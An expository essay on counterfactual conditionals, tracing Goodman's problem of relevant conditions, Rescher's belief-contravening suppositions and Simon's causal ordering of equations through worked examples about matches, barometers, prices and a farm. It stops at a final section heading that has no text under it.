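# Counterfactual conditionals, causal order and reasoning about changes in structure

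## The problem of deciding what would have been the case

A counterfactual conditional is a sentence of the form "if A were true, B would be the case". The "if" part is the antecedent and the "would" part is the consequent. People usually say such a sentence when they take A to be false, as in "If I had struck this match, it would have lit", said of a match still in its box. People use counterfactuals when they assign blame or weigh a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes how philosophers have also used them to analyse causation, knowledge, ability and much else. On one well-known view, a rock caused a window to shatter because the window would have stayed whole if nobody had thrown the rock.

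The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the antecedent of such a conditional may be true. For example, a doctor who argues that Jones took arsenic may say that if Jones had taken it, he would show just the symptoms he has now. But the hard cases are those in which the antecedent is false, because then there is nothing to observe. If nobody struck a match, for instance, there is no flame to examine.

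Counterfactuals differ from indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually so. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated accepts the first sentence, the indicative. The second, the counterfactual, is false unless another gunman was ready. (David Lewis credited the pair to Ernest Adams, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own sentences of 1970 were about whether Kennedy would be alive today.) The two sentences join nearly the same clauses, so the difference must lie in which facts the reasoner keeps. A reasoner judging the indicative keeps the fact that somebody killed Kennedy and looks for another culprit.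 Judging the counterfactual means dropping that fact, keeping what one knows of Dallas up to the shooting, and asking what would have happened next.

### Why the conditional of elementary logic will not do

Logic textbooks offer the material conditional as a reading of "if". It is false when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, and true in every other case. Gottlob Frege built it into his logic in 1879, and Bertrand Russell adopted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* calls it "logic's first surprise", since students seldom find it obviously right.

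The material conditional cannot distinguish true counterfactuals from false ones, because it is true whenever its antecedent is false. If a match stayed in its box and I never struck it, the material conditional "if I struck it, it lit" is true, but so is "if I struck it, it stayed cold", and so is every other material conditional with the same antecedent.

No other rule based only on the truth or falsity of the two parts will work either. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) pointed out that one may know whether the baseball player Willie Mays played in the American League, and whether he hit four hundred, without knowing whether he would have hit four hundred if he had played there. The obvious repair is to say that a conditional asserts some causal or logical connection between its parts, but this does not quite solve the problem. Stalnaker imagined someone in the 1960s who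 thought American use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam was inevitable for domestic reasons. That person would agree that the United States would use them if China entered the war, but would see no link between the two events.

Stalnaker replaced these rules with a procedure extended from a suggestion of F. P. Ramsey's. You add the antecedent hypothetically to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether the consequent is then true. If you have no opinion about the antecedent, you don't need to make any adjustments. If you believe it is false, adding it produces a contradiction, so you have to give up some of your beliefs. Nicholas Rescher called such an assumption a belief-contravening supposition. You can restore consistency in more than one way, and different ways lead to different consequents.

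### Goodman's two problems

Nelson Goodman stated the difficulty in 1947 in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, the starting point for most later work. On his account, a counterfactual is true when its antecedent and consequent are connected in a certain way, but the connection is rarely one of logic alone. Striking a match does not logically imply that it lights, since the match must also be dry and well made, and there must be enough oxygen in the air. Someone who says "if the match had been struck, it would have lit" takes these conditions for granted and infers "it lit" from them and the antecedent together.

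Goodman drew two problems from this. The first is "to define relevant conditions", that is, to say which true sentences one may combine with the antecedent. The second is to say what a natural law is, because the antecedent and the conditions together yield the consequent only with the help of such a law.

The first problem is harder than it looks. *Goodman and Parry on Counterfactuals* (Chateaubriand, 2011) reconstructs and numbers Goodman's successive attempts to solve it, so readers can see where each one goes wrong.

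If the antecedent is that I struck the match, we cannot combine it with every true sentence, because one of them is that I did not strike the match. The two contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. So Goodman tried admitting only true sentences that are compatible with the antecedent, meaning that the two do not lead by law to a contradiction. Suppose that Jones is in neither of the Carolinas, and consider "If Jones were in Carolina, he would be in North Carolina". It is true that Jones is not in South Carolina, and this is compatible with his being somewhere in Carolina. Together, these imply that he is in North Carolina. But it is also true that he is not in North Carolina, so by the same reasoning he would be in South Carolina. The definition therefore makes both conditionals true, although they cannot both be right.

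Goodman therefore added a consistency clause. Write A for the antecedent, C for the consequent and S for a set of background facts. The counterfactual is true if

- there is a true S, compatible with A, such that A and S together lead by law to C, and
- there is no true S′, also compatible with A, such that A and S′ together lead by law to not-C.

(Both S and S′ must also be compatible with C and with not-C, so that neither settles the matter without help from A.)

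In the match example, the relevant law is roughly that every well-made, dry match lights when someone scratches it in enough oxygen. The match was in fact dry, and it did not light. If we suppose that it was scratched and keep the fact that it was dry, the law implies that it lit. If we instead keep the fact that it did not light, the same law implies that it was not dry. The definition therefore supports "If I had scratched it, it would not have been dry" exactly as much as "If I had scratched it, it would have lit". Nearly everyone would assert the second and deny the first, and nothing in the definition explains why.

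### Where the definition becomes circular

Goodman's diagnosis is surely correct as far as it goes. If I had scratched the match, it would still have been dry but would no longer have been unlit. Goodman called a fact S cotenable with an antecedent A just when the counterfactual "if A were the case, S would not be the case" is false. Only cotenable facts may serve as relevant conditions.

Applying this definition leads to a circular argument. To show that the match would have lit if I had scratched it, one has to show that its dryness is cotenable with scratching, and so that "if I had scratched it, it would not have been dry" is false. The case for that sentence rested on the fact that the match did not light, so one has to show that this fact is *not* cotenable with scratching. But by the definition, it fails to be cotenable only if the match would have lit had I scratched it, which is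 what one set out to show.

Because the definition of cotenability is circular, it supports whichever verdict a reasoner starts with. Suppose someone denies that the match would have lit if scratched, and holds instead that it would not have been dry. Then its dryness is not cotenable with scratching, but its staying unlit is, and it follows from the facts now admitted that the match would not have been dry.

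A second difficulty would remain even if we already knew which facts were cotenable with an antecedent. Two facts may each be cotenable with it without being jointly cotenable with it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. In the Jones example, if neither Carolina conditional is true, then "Jones is not in North Carolina" and "Jones is not in South Carolina" both pass Goodman's test, but nobody can keep both while supposing that he is in Carolina.

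### Attempts to repair the definition

In 1957 W. T. Parry showed that Goodman's consistency-clause definition, which tries to do without cotenability, was far from succeeding. Since I did not strike the match, the material conditional "either I did not strike it or a bell rang" is true. It is also compatible with my striking the match, and together with that antecedent it implies that a bell rang. Any consequent compatible with the antecedent therefore satisfies the first half of the definition. "Either I did not strike it or it did not light" is true for the same reason, and under the second half of the definition it is enough to disqualify the correct claim that the match would have lit.

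Chateaubriand worked out which counterfactuals satisfy the definition. Leaving aside impossible combinations, a counterfactual satisfies it only if A leads by law to C without further premises, or C leads by law to A. The match conditional fails because it needs further premises about dryness and oxygen. The Carolina pair, which Goodman introduced the clause to exclude, satisfies the definition if one takes the geography as given, because being in North Carolina implies being in Carolina.

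Goodman answered Parry by barring any background sentence that follows by law from the falsity of the antecedent. This excludes Parry's sentences as they stand, but not when they are conjoined with an irrelevant truth. "Socrates died in 399 B.C." does not follow from my leaving a match alone, so the conjunction of that sentence with Parry's does not follow either, and the same argument can be made using the conjunction.

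Parry himself proposed that the background facts must contain nothing about where Jones actually is, because whoever says "If Jones were in Carolina" sets aside his actual whereabouts and leaves other things as they are. Goodman replied that this was too special, since it covered only conditionals about location, and too vague, since it is unclear which facts count as "about" his location. He also gave a counterexample to the formal version of the proposal. If Jones is actually in South Dakota, he is in a state north of South Carolina and in a state whose name contains the word "South". Parry's formal test allows both facts, but when combined with the supposition that Jones is in Carolina, the first implies that he is in North Carolina and the second that he is in South Carolina.

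Chateaubriand agreed with Parry on the main point, that Parry's formula fails but the idea behind it may still be sound. One ought to ask what distinguishes information that may legitimately support a counterfactual from information that may not, instead of admitting the illegitimate kind and hoping that a consistency clause will cancel it out. The clause can cancel too much. Suppose Jones lives in North Carolina near the Virginia border and commutes to work in Virginia. It could then easily be true that he would be in North Carolina if he were in Carolina at all. This counterfactual is supported by a fact about how Jones comes to be where he is, not by the syntax of the sentences that report his location.

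Goodman's second problem, which resembles the first, is how to distinguish laws from accidental generalisations, since both can be true and have the form "all Fs are Gs". The generalisation about matches is a law, and it supports a claim about a match that nobody struck. Every coin in somebody's pocket may be silver by accident, but it does not follow that a copper penny would have been silver if it had been in that pocket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman saw no obvious way to specify the laws except as the generalisations that support counterfactuals, which does not help someone who wants to use laws to explain counterfactuals. Not everyone accepts that description of laws. Goodman reprinted the paper as the opening chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he went on to look for what distinguishes laws from accidents in how some generalisations,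 but not others, gain support from their past instances.

### Two inferences that break down

If the facts we may hold fixed depend on the antecedent, then changing the antecedent may change which facts those are, and some inferences that are valid in elementary logic should be invalid for counterfactuals. Two of these inferences matter in what follows.

The first is strengthening the antecedent, the step from "if A, then C" to "if A and B, then C". In Stalnaker's example, the same match would light if I struck it, but it does not follow that it would light if I had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. The longer antecedent removes a fact that the shorter one left in place, namely that the match is dry.

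The second is contraposition, the step from "if A, then C" to "if not C, then not A". Lewis imagined a party that Olga attended and Boris did not. Boris wanted to go but stayed at home to avoid Olga, who was hoping to see him. So if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, because without her there he would have gone. The match example showed a similar problem, since the absurd claim about dampness came from reading the law about matches backward.

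Some philosophers and linguists deny that these inferences fail, citing Irene Heim's observation that the order of the sentences matters. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won; but if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would not have" sounds fine. If the broken-leg sentence comes first, the other sounds wrong. On their view, the inferences are valid as long as the context stays fixed, and the apparent counterexamples depend on a shift in which possibilities the speakers have in mind. The dispute continues, but Goodman's problem would remain even if they were right, because they would still have to explain which possibilities come into consideration when somebody mentions a broken leg, and why the one in which the athlete races against snails does not.

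Context certainly helps determine what would have been the case. In W. V. Quine's example, if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, if we are talking about his ruthlessness, or catapults, if we are talking about the weapons he knew. Purpose and topic settle which Caesar we have in mind, but not whether striking a match would dry it, wet it or light it. If everything were left to context, we could not call the perverse reasoner mistaken. One influential answer is to rank possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) by their similarity to the actual one. Another is based on how the system itself works.

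### The barometer and the weather

That second answer comes from people who wanted to predict the results of actions. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, gave a simple practical example of the problem using the weather and a barometer. Someone who has watched both long enough can predict either from the other very well without knowing which depends on which. But the record of past readings, however long, cannot show whether moving the barometer's needle by hand would change the weather, because the record would look the same if barometers governed the weather.

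Nobody seriously doubts the answer in the barometer example, so another example has more at stake. Eating foods high in cholesterol is associated with heart disease, and a government is considering banning them. From the association alone, it can at best predict how the ban would change people's cholesterol intake. Whether heart disease would then decline depends on how intake affects blood cholesterol and how blood cholesterol affects the heart.

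Stating such problems exactly requires a small vocabulary, which Druzdzel and Simon took from economics. A *variable* is a quantity or feature that can take different values, such as the air pressure *p* or the barometer's reading *r*. An *equation* states how the values of certain variables are related; for a good barometer, with both quantities in the same units, it is *r* = *p*. A *mechanism* is a distinct process in the system that ties certain variables together. In the barometer, it is the device through which the air pushes the needle. Investigators can often find and test mechanisms directly. Druzdzel and Simon mention a car's clutch, whose plates one can touch and whose role anyone can demonstrate by starting the engine and pressing the pedal. In economics and the other social sciences, mechanisms are harder to see, so investigators must rely more on theory, or on knowledge of laws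 and institutions such as tax schedules.

A variable is *exogenous* if its value is set outside the system under study, and *endogenous* if the system determines it. For someone studying the barometer, pressure is exogenous and the reading is endogenous. The labels depend on what the system includes. In a model of the whole atmosphere, pressure is endogenous.

Last, a *structural change* is a change in one or more of the mechanisms, not just in values. When a storm approaches and the barometer's needle falls, values change but the barometer works as before. Pushing the needle down by hand is a structural change, because the air no longer determines the reading. Experience of changes in values is a poor guide to structural changes, because all of it comes from a time when the old mechanism still operated.

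Druzdzel and Simon remark that philosophers have known this problem as that of the counterfactual conditional. Suppose that the needle had pointed to "storm" on a day that was in fact fine. This supposition conflicts with the combined beliefs that the weather was fine and that the barometer was working properly. If we give up the belief that the weather was fine, we conclude that a storm would have been coming. If we instead give up the belief that the barometer was working, as we should if the supposition is that somebody pushed the needle, we conclude that the day would still have been fine. The equation *r* = *p* does not determine which belief to give up, because it can be solved equally well for the reading or for the pressure. The direction of dependence has to come from the rest of the system to which the equation belongs.

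## How a causal order is found in a set of equations

A single symmetric equation such as *r* = *p* has a causal direction only once the modeller decides which variable is exogenous. That variable may be the less obvious one. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, mention a broken thermometer whose reading someone uses to adjust the heating, so the room's temperature depends on the reading.

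In papers of 1952 and 1953, Herbert Simon proposed that a set of equations can have an asymmetric order even though each equation is symmetric. He published the second paper with the Cowles Commission, whose economists originated the study of structural economic models. According to the economist LeRoy, they saw the lack of clarity in discussions of causation as a serious problem. Many philosophers of the time wanted to drop the word "cause", and Fennell (2005) shows in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics* that Simon shared much of their suspicion. He believed that observation reveals only recurring associations and wrote that causal orderings are "simply properties of the scientist's model", so he looked for the order in the model's equations.

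### The algorithm

Simon's method applies to a self-contained set of equations, which has as many equations as variables and no subset with fewer variables than equations. The second condition excludes cases like three equations in *x*, *y* and *z*, two of which contain only *x*. Those two either contradict or repeat each other, leaving only one equation to determine both *y* and *z*.

A system usually has fewer equations for its mechanisms than variables. The modeller makes the set self-contained by choosing which variables are exogenous and adding an equation for each that sets its value. The algorithm then runs as follows.

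1. Find every minimal self-contained subset, that is, every self-contained subset with no smaller one inside it.
2. Solve each of these subsets for its variables.
3. Substitute the values into the remaining equations, which now have fewer unknowns.
4. Treat the remaining equations as a new set and start again, until none are left.

The *order* of a subset is the step at which it is found, counting from zero, and its *degree* is the number of equations in it. If a variable solved at an earlier step appears in the equations of a later subset, it is a direct causal predecessor of the variables that subset determines.

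There is always a minimal subset. The whole set is self-contained, so it is either minimal or contains a smaller self-contained subset, and the same is true of that subset. The search for smaller subsets must end because there are finitely many equations. The equations that remain after a substitution are also self-contained. They have lost as many variables as equations, and no group of them can have too few unknowns, because that group and the solved equations together would then have had too few variables in the original set.

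The minimal subsets can be solved in any order because no two of them share a variable. This follows from Simon's theorem that the overlap of two self-contained subsets is itself self-contained. Gonçalves and Porto (2015), in *A note on the complexity of the causal ordering problem*, prove it by counting equations and variables. Suppose that a minimal subset of three equations and another of four have no equation in common but share a variable. Together they have seven equations and at most six variables, but any seven equations in a self-contained set must contain at least seven variables. If the two subsets do share equations, the shared equations cannot form a self-contained subset, so they contain more variables than equations. The two subsets together then have fewer variables than equations, which is again impossible.

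### Drunk driving, accidents and deaths

Druzdzel and Simon illustrate the method with a small model of road safety. Its variables are the percentage of drunk drivers on the road (*d*), the frequency of accidents (*a*) and the number of deaths as a proportion of the people involved in accidents (*m*). They leave the coefficients general and include error terms. The numbers here are invented for illustration, with *m* in deaths per hundred people involved:

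- drinking equation: *d* = 10
- accident equation: *a* = 5 + 2*d*
- death equation: *m* = 2 + 0.4*a*

Only the drinking equation contains a single variable, so it is the only minimal subset at step zero, and it gives *d* = 10. Substituting that value leaves one unknown in the accident equation, which gives *a* = 5 + 20 = 25. The death equation then gives *m* = 2 + 10 = 12. So drinking comes before accidents, which come before deaths. Every subset here has degree one.

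We can see what the order means by changing one constant at a time.

| Change | *d* | *a* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| 10 becomes 20 in the drinking equation | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 5 becomes 15 in the accident equation | 10 | 35 | 16 |
| 2 becomes 5 in the death equation | 10 | 25 | 15 |

Each change affects the variable that the altered equation determines and the variables after it, but none before it. Simon proved more generally that if the constants or coefficients of one equation in a minimal subset change, the variables that subset determines and those that depend on them will "in general" change, while all the others keep their values.

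The words "in general" are there because influences can cancel out. Suppose that the authorities send out more ambulances when there is more drunk driving, so that the death equation becomes *m* = 2 + 0.4*a* − 0.8*d*. Then *m* is 4 whatever the value of *d*, although *d* still comes before *m* in the order. Fennell cites the economist Kevin Hoover's argument that such exact cancelling may be quite likely in an economy, because people who are trying to keep something steady choose their responses to have this effect.

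The algorithm uses only information about which variables appear in which equations, so a modeller who believes that drinking affects accidents can derive the same order without knowing how strong the effect is.

### Equivalent equations with different orders

Algebra lets us replace a set of equations with another that has exactly the same solution, but this can destroy the causal order. With the variables moved to the left, the road model is *d* = 10, *a* − 2*d* = 5 and *m* − 0.4*a* = 2. Druzdzel and Simon add the drinking equation to the death equation and put the sum in place of the drinking equation:

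- *m* − 0.4*a* + *d* = 12
- *a* − 2*d* = 5
- *m* − 0.4*a* = 2

The only solution is still *d* = 10, *a* = 25 and *m* = 12. But now no equation contains only one variable, and any two equations together contain all three. The only self-contained subset is the whole set, of degree three, so the algorithm finds no order. If the sum had replaced the death equation instead, the algorithm would still have found the original order, but with an added direct link from drinking to deaths.

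Druzdzel and Simon reject the rewritten model because its first equation would suggest a single mechanism involving drinking, accidents and deaths, and they do not believe that there is one. They call an equation *structural* if it describes one distinct mechanism. They write that this notion "is not mathematical, but semantic", so no calculation can show whether an equation is structural. Somebody who wanted to use the rewritten model to represent a law that made accidents less deadly, such as a seat-belt law, also could not tell which equation to alter, since *m* and *a* now appear together in two of them.

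Fennell has a more striking example, in which the rewriting reverses the order. Suppose that a government fixes the price *p* of some good, and that the quantity *q* that people buy depends on the price. With illustrative numbers again:

- *p* = 10
- *q* = 100 − 4*p*

The algorithm puts price before quantity in the original pair of equations. Substituting the price into the demand equation gives *q* = 60, and rearranging the demand equation gives *p* = 25 − 0.25*q*. These two equations are equivalent to the original pair, but the algorithm puts quantity before price when applied to them. Read literally, they describe a world in which something fixes how much people buy and the price adjusts.

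Changing the price does not show which pair is right, because either pair can match the result with a change to one equation. If the government raises the price to 12, people buy 52. In the rewritten pair, changing *q* = 60 to *q* = 52 makes the other equation give the correct price, *p* = 12. A change in demand is more revealing. Suppose that the good becomes more popular, so that people buy 10 more at every price. In the original pair, only the demand equation changes, to *q* = 110 − 4*p*. The price stays at 10, and people buy 70. In the rewritten pair, both equations have to change, to *q* = 70 and *p* = 27.5 − 0.25*q*, to keep the price at 10. It would be strange if two separate mechanisms changed together in exactly this way whenever tastes changed.

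This doesn't prove that the original pair is the right one, because it assumes that a change in tastes is a single change. Fennell illustrates the assumption with an imaginary box that has two dials, for price and quantity, and three levers on each of two opposite sides. The levers on one side correspond to the constants in one pair of equations, and the levers on the other side to the constants in the other pair. Moving the levers on either side makes the opposite levers move so that the two pairs of equations always agree. The causal order depends on which side the experimenter is standing on, but the dials never show which side that is.

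Even knowing which variables someone can control is not enough to determine the causal order. Let *g* be the price that the government announces, and compare two models in which *p* = *g*. In one, *q* = 100 − 4*p*, so people respond to the price they pay. In the other, *q* = 100 − 4*g*, so they respond to the announcement, which is then a common cause of price and quantity. The government controls *g* in both, and the models always give the same values for *p* and *q*. They differ only in whether *p* or *g* takes part in the mechanism of demand. Fennell therefore proposes a special equals sign for equations that describe mechanisms. It would allow us to move terms across the sign or multiply an equation by a constant, but not to add one equation to another.

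### Recognising a mechanism

If "structural" is a claim about mechanisms, we can check it only as well as we can identify the mechanisms. Simon wanted a test for each one. In 1957 he wrote that defining a mechanism operationally means specifying a way to find out whether it is operating, "other than by measuring the variables that the mechanism is supposed to connect". Measuring those variables would not be a useful test, because every equivalent set of equations fits the measured values equally well. The car clutch mentioned earlier easily meets Simon's requirement, because its plates can be inspected directly.

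For less tangible mechanisms, Druzdzel and Simon suggest relying on well-tested theories built on elementary principles such as "no action at a distance" and "no action without communication". For example, if buyers cannot have heard the government's announcement, it can affect them only through the price they see in the shop.

Claims that a variable is absent from a mechanism are often the weakest part of a model. Druzdzel and Simon assume that drinking is directly connected only with the number of accidents, not with the proportion of deaths. But drunk drivers may crash at higher speeds, in which case *d* belongs in the death equation as well. The causal order would stay the same, but less drinking would then reduce the death rate directly as well as through fewer accidents. Druzdzel and Simon accept that a causal order is subjective, in that it is only as good as the knowledge behind the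 model, but they think it is no more subjective than the rest of science.

### Whether the order only returns what the modeller put in

Druzdzel and Simon argue that a typical equation has no causal direction of its own. This is their reply to the objection that the algorithm adds nothing because the modeller must have had the causal directions in mind when writing the equations. Their example is a truss in a bridge. Its equations might specify only where it connects to the rest of the bridge. The direction of influence through the truss depends on the equations for the other parts, so in another bridge influence could run through the same truss the other way.

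For example, suppose that the government abolishes price control and that sellers offer *q* = 20 + 4*p*. Buyers behave as before, so *q* = 100 − 4*p* still describes demand. The price is again 10 and the quantity again 60, but neither equation can now be solved alone. The two form a single minimal subset of degree two, so price no longer comes before quantity in the causal order, even though the mechanism of demand has not changed.

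I think the reply refutes the claim that the direction was in each equation from the start, but not a weaker form of the objection.

 

Blom and colleagues point out that the choice of exogenous variables is causal background knowledge, because it assumes that nothing inside the system affects them. The algorithm then extends that direction to the other variables. Anyone who treats the wrong variable as exogenous, or includes a variable in a mechanism where it doesn't belong, will get a wrong order without warning.

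Still, deriving an order from such assumptions is useful when it is hard to see by eye. Gonçalves and Porto give an example with seven equations. Three of them fix *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. The other four contain these variables:

- *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅
- *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅
- *x*₄ and *x*₆
- *x*₅ and *x*₇

Once the first three values are known, *x*₄ and *x*₅ have to be solved together, and only then *x*₆ and *x*₇. So *x*₇ depends on *x*₂, although no equation contains both. According to LeRoy, economists worry about "where the arrows come from" in causal diagrams. They derive their models from assumptions about preferences, resources and markets, and no arrows appear in those derivations. Simon's method addresses this worry by having the modeller derive the arrows from the equations.

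### The cost of finding the order

Checking every subset of a large set of equations would take far too long, since thirty equations have more than a billion subsets. Gonçalves and Porto argue that Simon's algorithm has to solve an NP-hard problem, one at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof is about deciding whether a set has a self-contained subset of exactly a given size. The algorithm does not have to decide this, because it only has to find the minimal self-contained subsets, whatever their size.

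The computer scientist P. P. Nayak found a fast method in the 1990s. It pairs each equation with a different variable that appears in it, then draws an arrow to that variable from each of the other variables in the equation. Variables on a loop of arrows belong to the same subset. In the original road model, the only pairing matches each equation with the variable it determines, and the arrows run from *d* to *a* to *m*. In the rewritten model, every pairing produces a loop through all three variables.

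There may be several ways to pair equations with variables, but they all give the same order. Gonçalves and Porto show that the time needed grows at most in proportion to the number of variables multiplied by the number of times variables appear in the equations. Blom and colleagues prove that the faster method gives the same result as Simon's. Engineers already rely on this kind of analysis. In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, Mooij (2026) notes that users of the modelling language Modelica write equations without directions, and the software works out the causal order.

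### An order among laws

Simon's 1952 paper applied the same idea to sentences, which brings it closer to Goodman's problem. As Fennell explains it, there are *condition sentences*, about what an experimenter or nature can set directly, and *observation sentences*, about what one then observes. Laws connect the two. The price-control example needs two laws:

- If the government sets the price at 10, the price is 10.
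- If demand follows its usual pattern, the price is 10 if and only if people buy 60.

The law of demand is symmetric, like the demand equation, because "if and only if" works in both directions. But if the condition in the law about the government holds, that law is enough to establish the price, while both laws are needed to establish how much people buy. The sentence about the price therefore comes before the sentence about the quantity in the causal order.

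Nicholas Rescher, whose term "belief-contravening supposition" appeared earlier, took an interest in this work and published remarks on an analysis of the causal relation in 1954. Simon published further remarks in 1955. A review in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, *Herbert A. Simon. On the definition of the causal relation* (1956), covers both sets of remarks along with Simon's papers. In 1966, Rescher and Simon published a joint paper that used causal order to decide which beliefs to give up.

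## Simon and Rescher's rule for choosing which facts to give up

In *Cause and Counterfactual* (1966), Simon and Rescher combined Simon's causal ordering with a method Rescher had already published for reasoning from assumptions one rejects. The ordering shows only which variables depend on which. Rescher's method is a procedure for giving up beliefs, and it works only if the reasoner can rank them. Simon later reprinted the paper in *Models of Discovery and Other Topics in the Methods of Science* (1977), next to his own papers on causal order.

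### Rescher's method

Rescher set out the method in the article *Belief-Contravening Suppositions* (1961) and at greater length in the book *Hypothetical Reasoning* (1964). Belnap proposed an amendment to it in *Rescher's Hypothetical Reasoning* (1979), and Rescher returned to the subject in 2007.

Whether a supposition is belief-contravening depends on who makes it. "Jones took arsenic" contravenes the beliefs of a doctor who has ruled out poison, but not those of a doctor who suspects it. Giving up the one belief that directly contradicts the supposition is seldom enough, because other beliefs together often imply that the supposition is false.

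1. Write down the accepted statements that bear on the matter.
2. Remove the statement that denies the supposition, and add the supposition.
3. Find each smallest group of the other statements that still contradicts the supposition.
4. From each group, give up the statement with the lowest rank. If several share the lowest rank, try giving up each of them in turn.
5. Accept the counterfactual if its consequent follows from what is left, however the ties in step 4 are broken.

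Rescher called the ranks *modal categories*. In logic, "modal" means concerning necessity and possibility, and the highest categories contain the statements that the reasoner treats as closest to necessary while the supposition is in force.

Rescher (2007), in *Conditionals*, used four ranks. Statements about what words mean come at the top, followed by statements about what exists, then laws, and finally particular facts. Crafa and Russo (2013), in *Causality in concurrent systems*, explain the ranks with one of his examples: "If this rubber band were made of copper, it would conduct electricity." The relevant beliefs are these:

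- The band is made of rubber.
- The band is not made of copper.
- The band does not conduct electricity.
- Things made of rubber do not conduct electricity.
- Things made of copper do conduct electricity.

If we suppose that the band is copper, the law about copper implies that it conducts. We then have to give up either that law or the belief that the band does not conduct. Laws take priority over particular facts, so we give up the belief about the band and accept the counterfactual. We also have to give up the belief that the band is made of rubber, because the law about rubber would otherwise imply that it does not conduct. Crafa and Russo leave out this step.

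For counterfactuals, Rescher ranked statements by "generality of scope and fundamentality of bearing", because giving up a law loses more information than giving up a single fact. This ranking does not depend on certainty. Somebody who has just tested the band with a battery and a bulb may be surer that it does not conduct than of any general statement about copper. Rescher thought people should keep the statement with the best evidence when they want to find out what is actually the case.

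The rule often ranks conflicting facts equally. Suppose Napoleon were Julius Caesar. Napoleon would have been dead by the year 100 if we keep the fact that Caesar was, but Caesar would have been alive in 1800 if we keep the fact that Napoleon was. Both are particular facts, so the rule favors neither, and we can accept only that one or the other would have been the case. Goodman's Carolina puzzle has the same result. The facts that Jones is not in North Carolina and that he is not in South Carolina rank equally, so we accept only that he would be in one of the two states, and we avoid the pair of incompatible conditionals.

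Crafa and Russo point out that this makes a counterfactual easier to reject than to establish. Establishing it requires checking every way of restoring consistency, but one way that leads to the opposite conclusion is enough to reject it. Rejecting a counterfactual in this sense does not mean accepting the opposite counterfactual, which may fail too, as it does for Napoleon and Caesar.

### Why ranking by generality does not settle the match example

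Goodman's match is more difficult for Rescher's four ranks. When we suppose that somebody struck it, the law about matches outranks the facts, so we keep the law. But "it was dry" and "it did not light" are both particular facts and have the same rank, so we can't use the ranks to choose between them. We can conclude only that the match would have lit or would have been damp. That is true, but anyone who has used matches would say that it would have lit.

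Rescher intended the four ranks as a default, to be used unless the particular case calls for a different order. So one could rank dryness above not lighting, perhaps because dryness is a lasting condition and lighting is a brief event, but this reason fails in other cases. Suppose a vase has stood unbroken on a shelf for a century, and there is no cushion on the stone floor below it at the moment. If somebody had just knocked the vase off the shelf, it would have broken. Here we give up the lasting fact that the vase is in one piece and keep the momentary fact that there is no cushion. Someone who ranked facts by how long they last would conclude instead that there would have been a cushion on the floor.

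The facts we keep in these two examples, that the match is dry and that the floor is bare, do not depend on the event we are supposing, but whether the match lights or the vase breaks does. A ranking that reflects this difference has to come from knowledge of what depends on what.

### Ranking facts by causal order

Simon and Rescher start from a complete structure, which is a set of equations that determines all of its variables. They define a causal order in this structure and argue that finding the order is equivalent to identifying the system's mechanisms.

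Someone who knows the mechanisms can write one equation for each and apply Simon's algorithm to find the causal order. Conversely, someone who knows the order can rule out many of the sets of equations that fit the same measurements. For instance, if price comes before quantity, a pair of equations that puts quantity first cannot describe the mechanisms.

But a sequence of variables sometimes leaves more than one candidate. In the road-safety model, suppose drinking does have a direct effect on the death rate, so that *m* = 2 + 0.4*a* + 0.1*d*. Adding the drinking equation, *d* = 10, turns this into *m* = 12 + 0.4*a* − 0.9*d*. Both versions contain the same variables, produce the same causal order and give *m* = 13. For a given number of accidents, though, more drinking raises the death rate in the original version and lowers it in the rewritten one. Choosing between them requires investigating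 the mechanism itself.

Simon and Rescher describe several techniques for identifying mechanisms. In a simple case, an experiment is enough. A farmer who puts a roof over half a wheat field will find that the wheat under the roof dies, but a farmer who mows half the field will find that rain still falls on both halves.

Simon and Rescher end their argument by analyzing counterfactuals. They express the antecedent as a belief-contravening supposition, sort the factual statements into modal categories according to the causal order, and use the order of those categories to resolve the contradiction.

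The following reconstruction applies the rule to an invented farm, with the laws in the top category and the facts below them in causal order. Wheat grows there if and only if the farmer sows the field and rain falls. The local price of wheat is low if the farm's wheat grows, and high otherwise. This year the farmer sowed the field, but no rain fell, no wheat grew, and the price was high. Rain and sowing are exogenous, so they have order zero, while growth has order one and the price has order two. What would have happened if it had rained?

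| Category | Accepted statement | On supposing rain |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Wheat grows if and only if the farmer sows and rain falls | keep |
| Laws | The price is low if and only if wheat grows | keep |
| Facts of order zero | The farmer sowed the field | keep |
| Facts of order zero | No rain fell | replace with the supposition |
| Facts of order one | No wheat grew | give up |
| Facts of order two | The price was high | give up |

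If we suppose that it rained, the growth law means we cannot keep both "the farmer sowed" and "no wheat grew". If all particular facts had the same rank, we could give up either one, so we could not rule out that the farmer would have left the field unsown if it had rained. But sowing comes before growth in the causal order, so we keep the sowing and conclude that the wheat would have grown and the price would have been low.

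The match example has the same structure, with striking in place of rain and dryness in place of sowing. Dryness comes before lighting in the causal order, so the match would have lit.

### Supposing a cause absent

The next year rain falls, the farmer sows, the wheat grows, and the price is low. By the growth law, no wheat would have grown if it had not rained, and by the price law, the price would then have been high. We give up the facts about the wheat and the price but keep the sowing, so the farmer would still have sown.

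Rescher's four ranks lead to the same answer without using the causal order. Wheat can't grow without rain, whatever the farmer does, so the supposition and the growth law together contradict the fact that wheat grew, and no other fact could be given up instead. The causal order matters only when giving up any one of two or more facts would restore consistency.

### Supposing an effect absent

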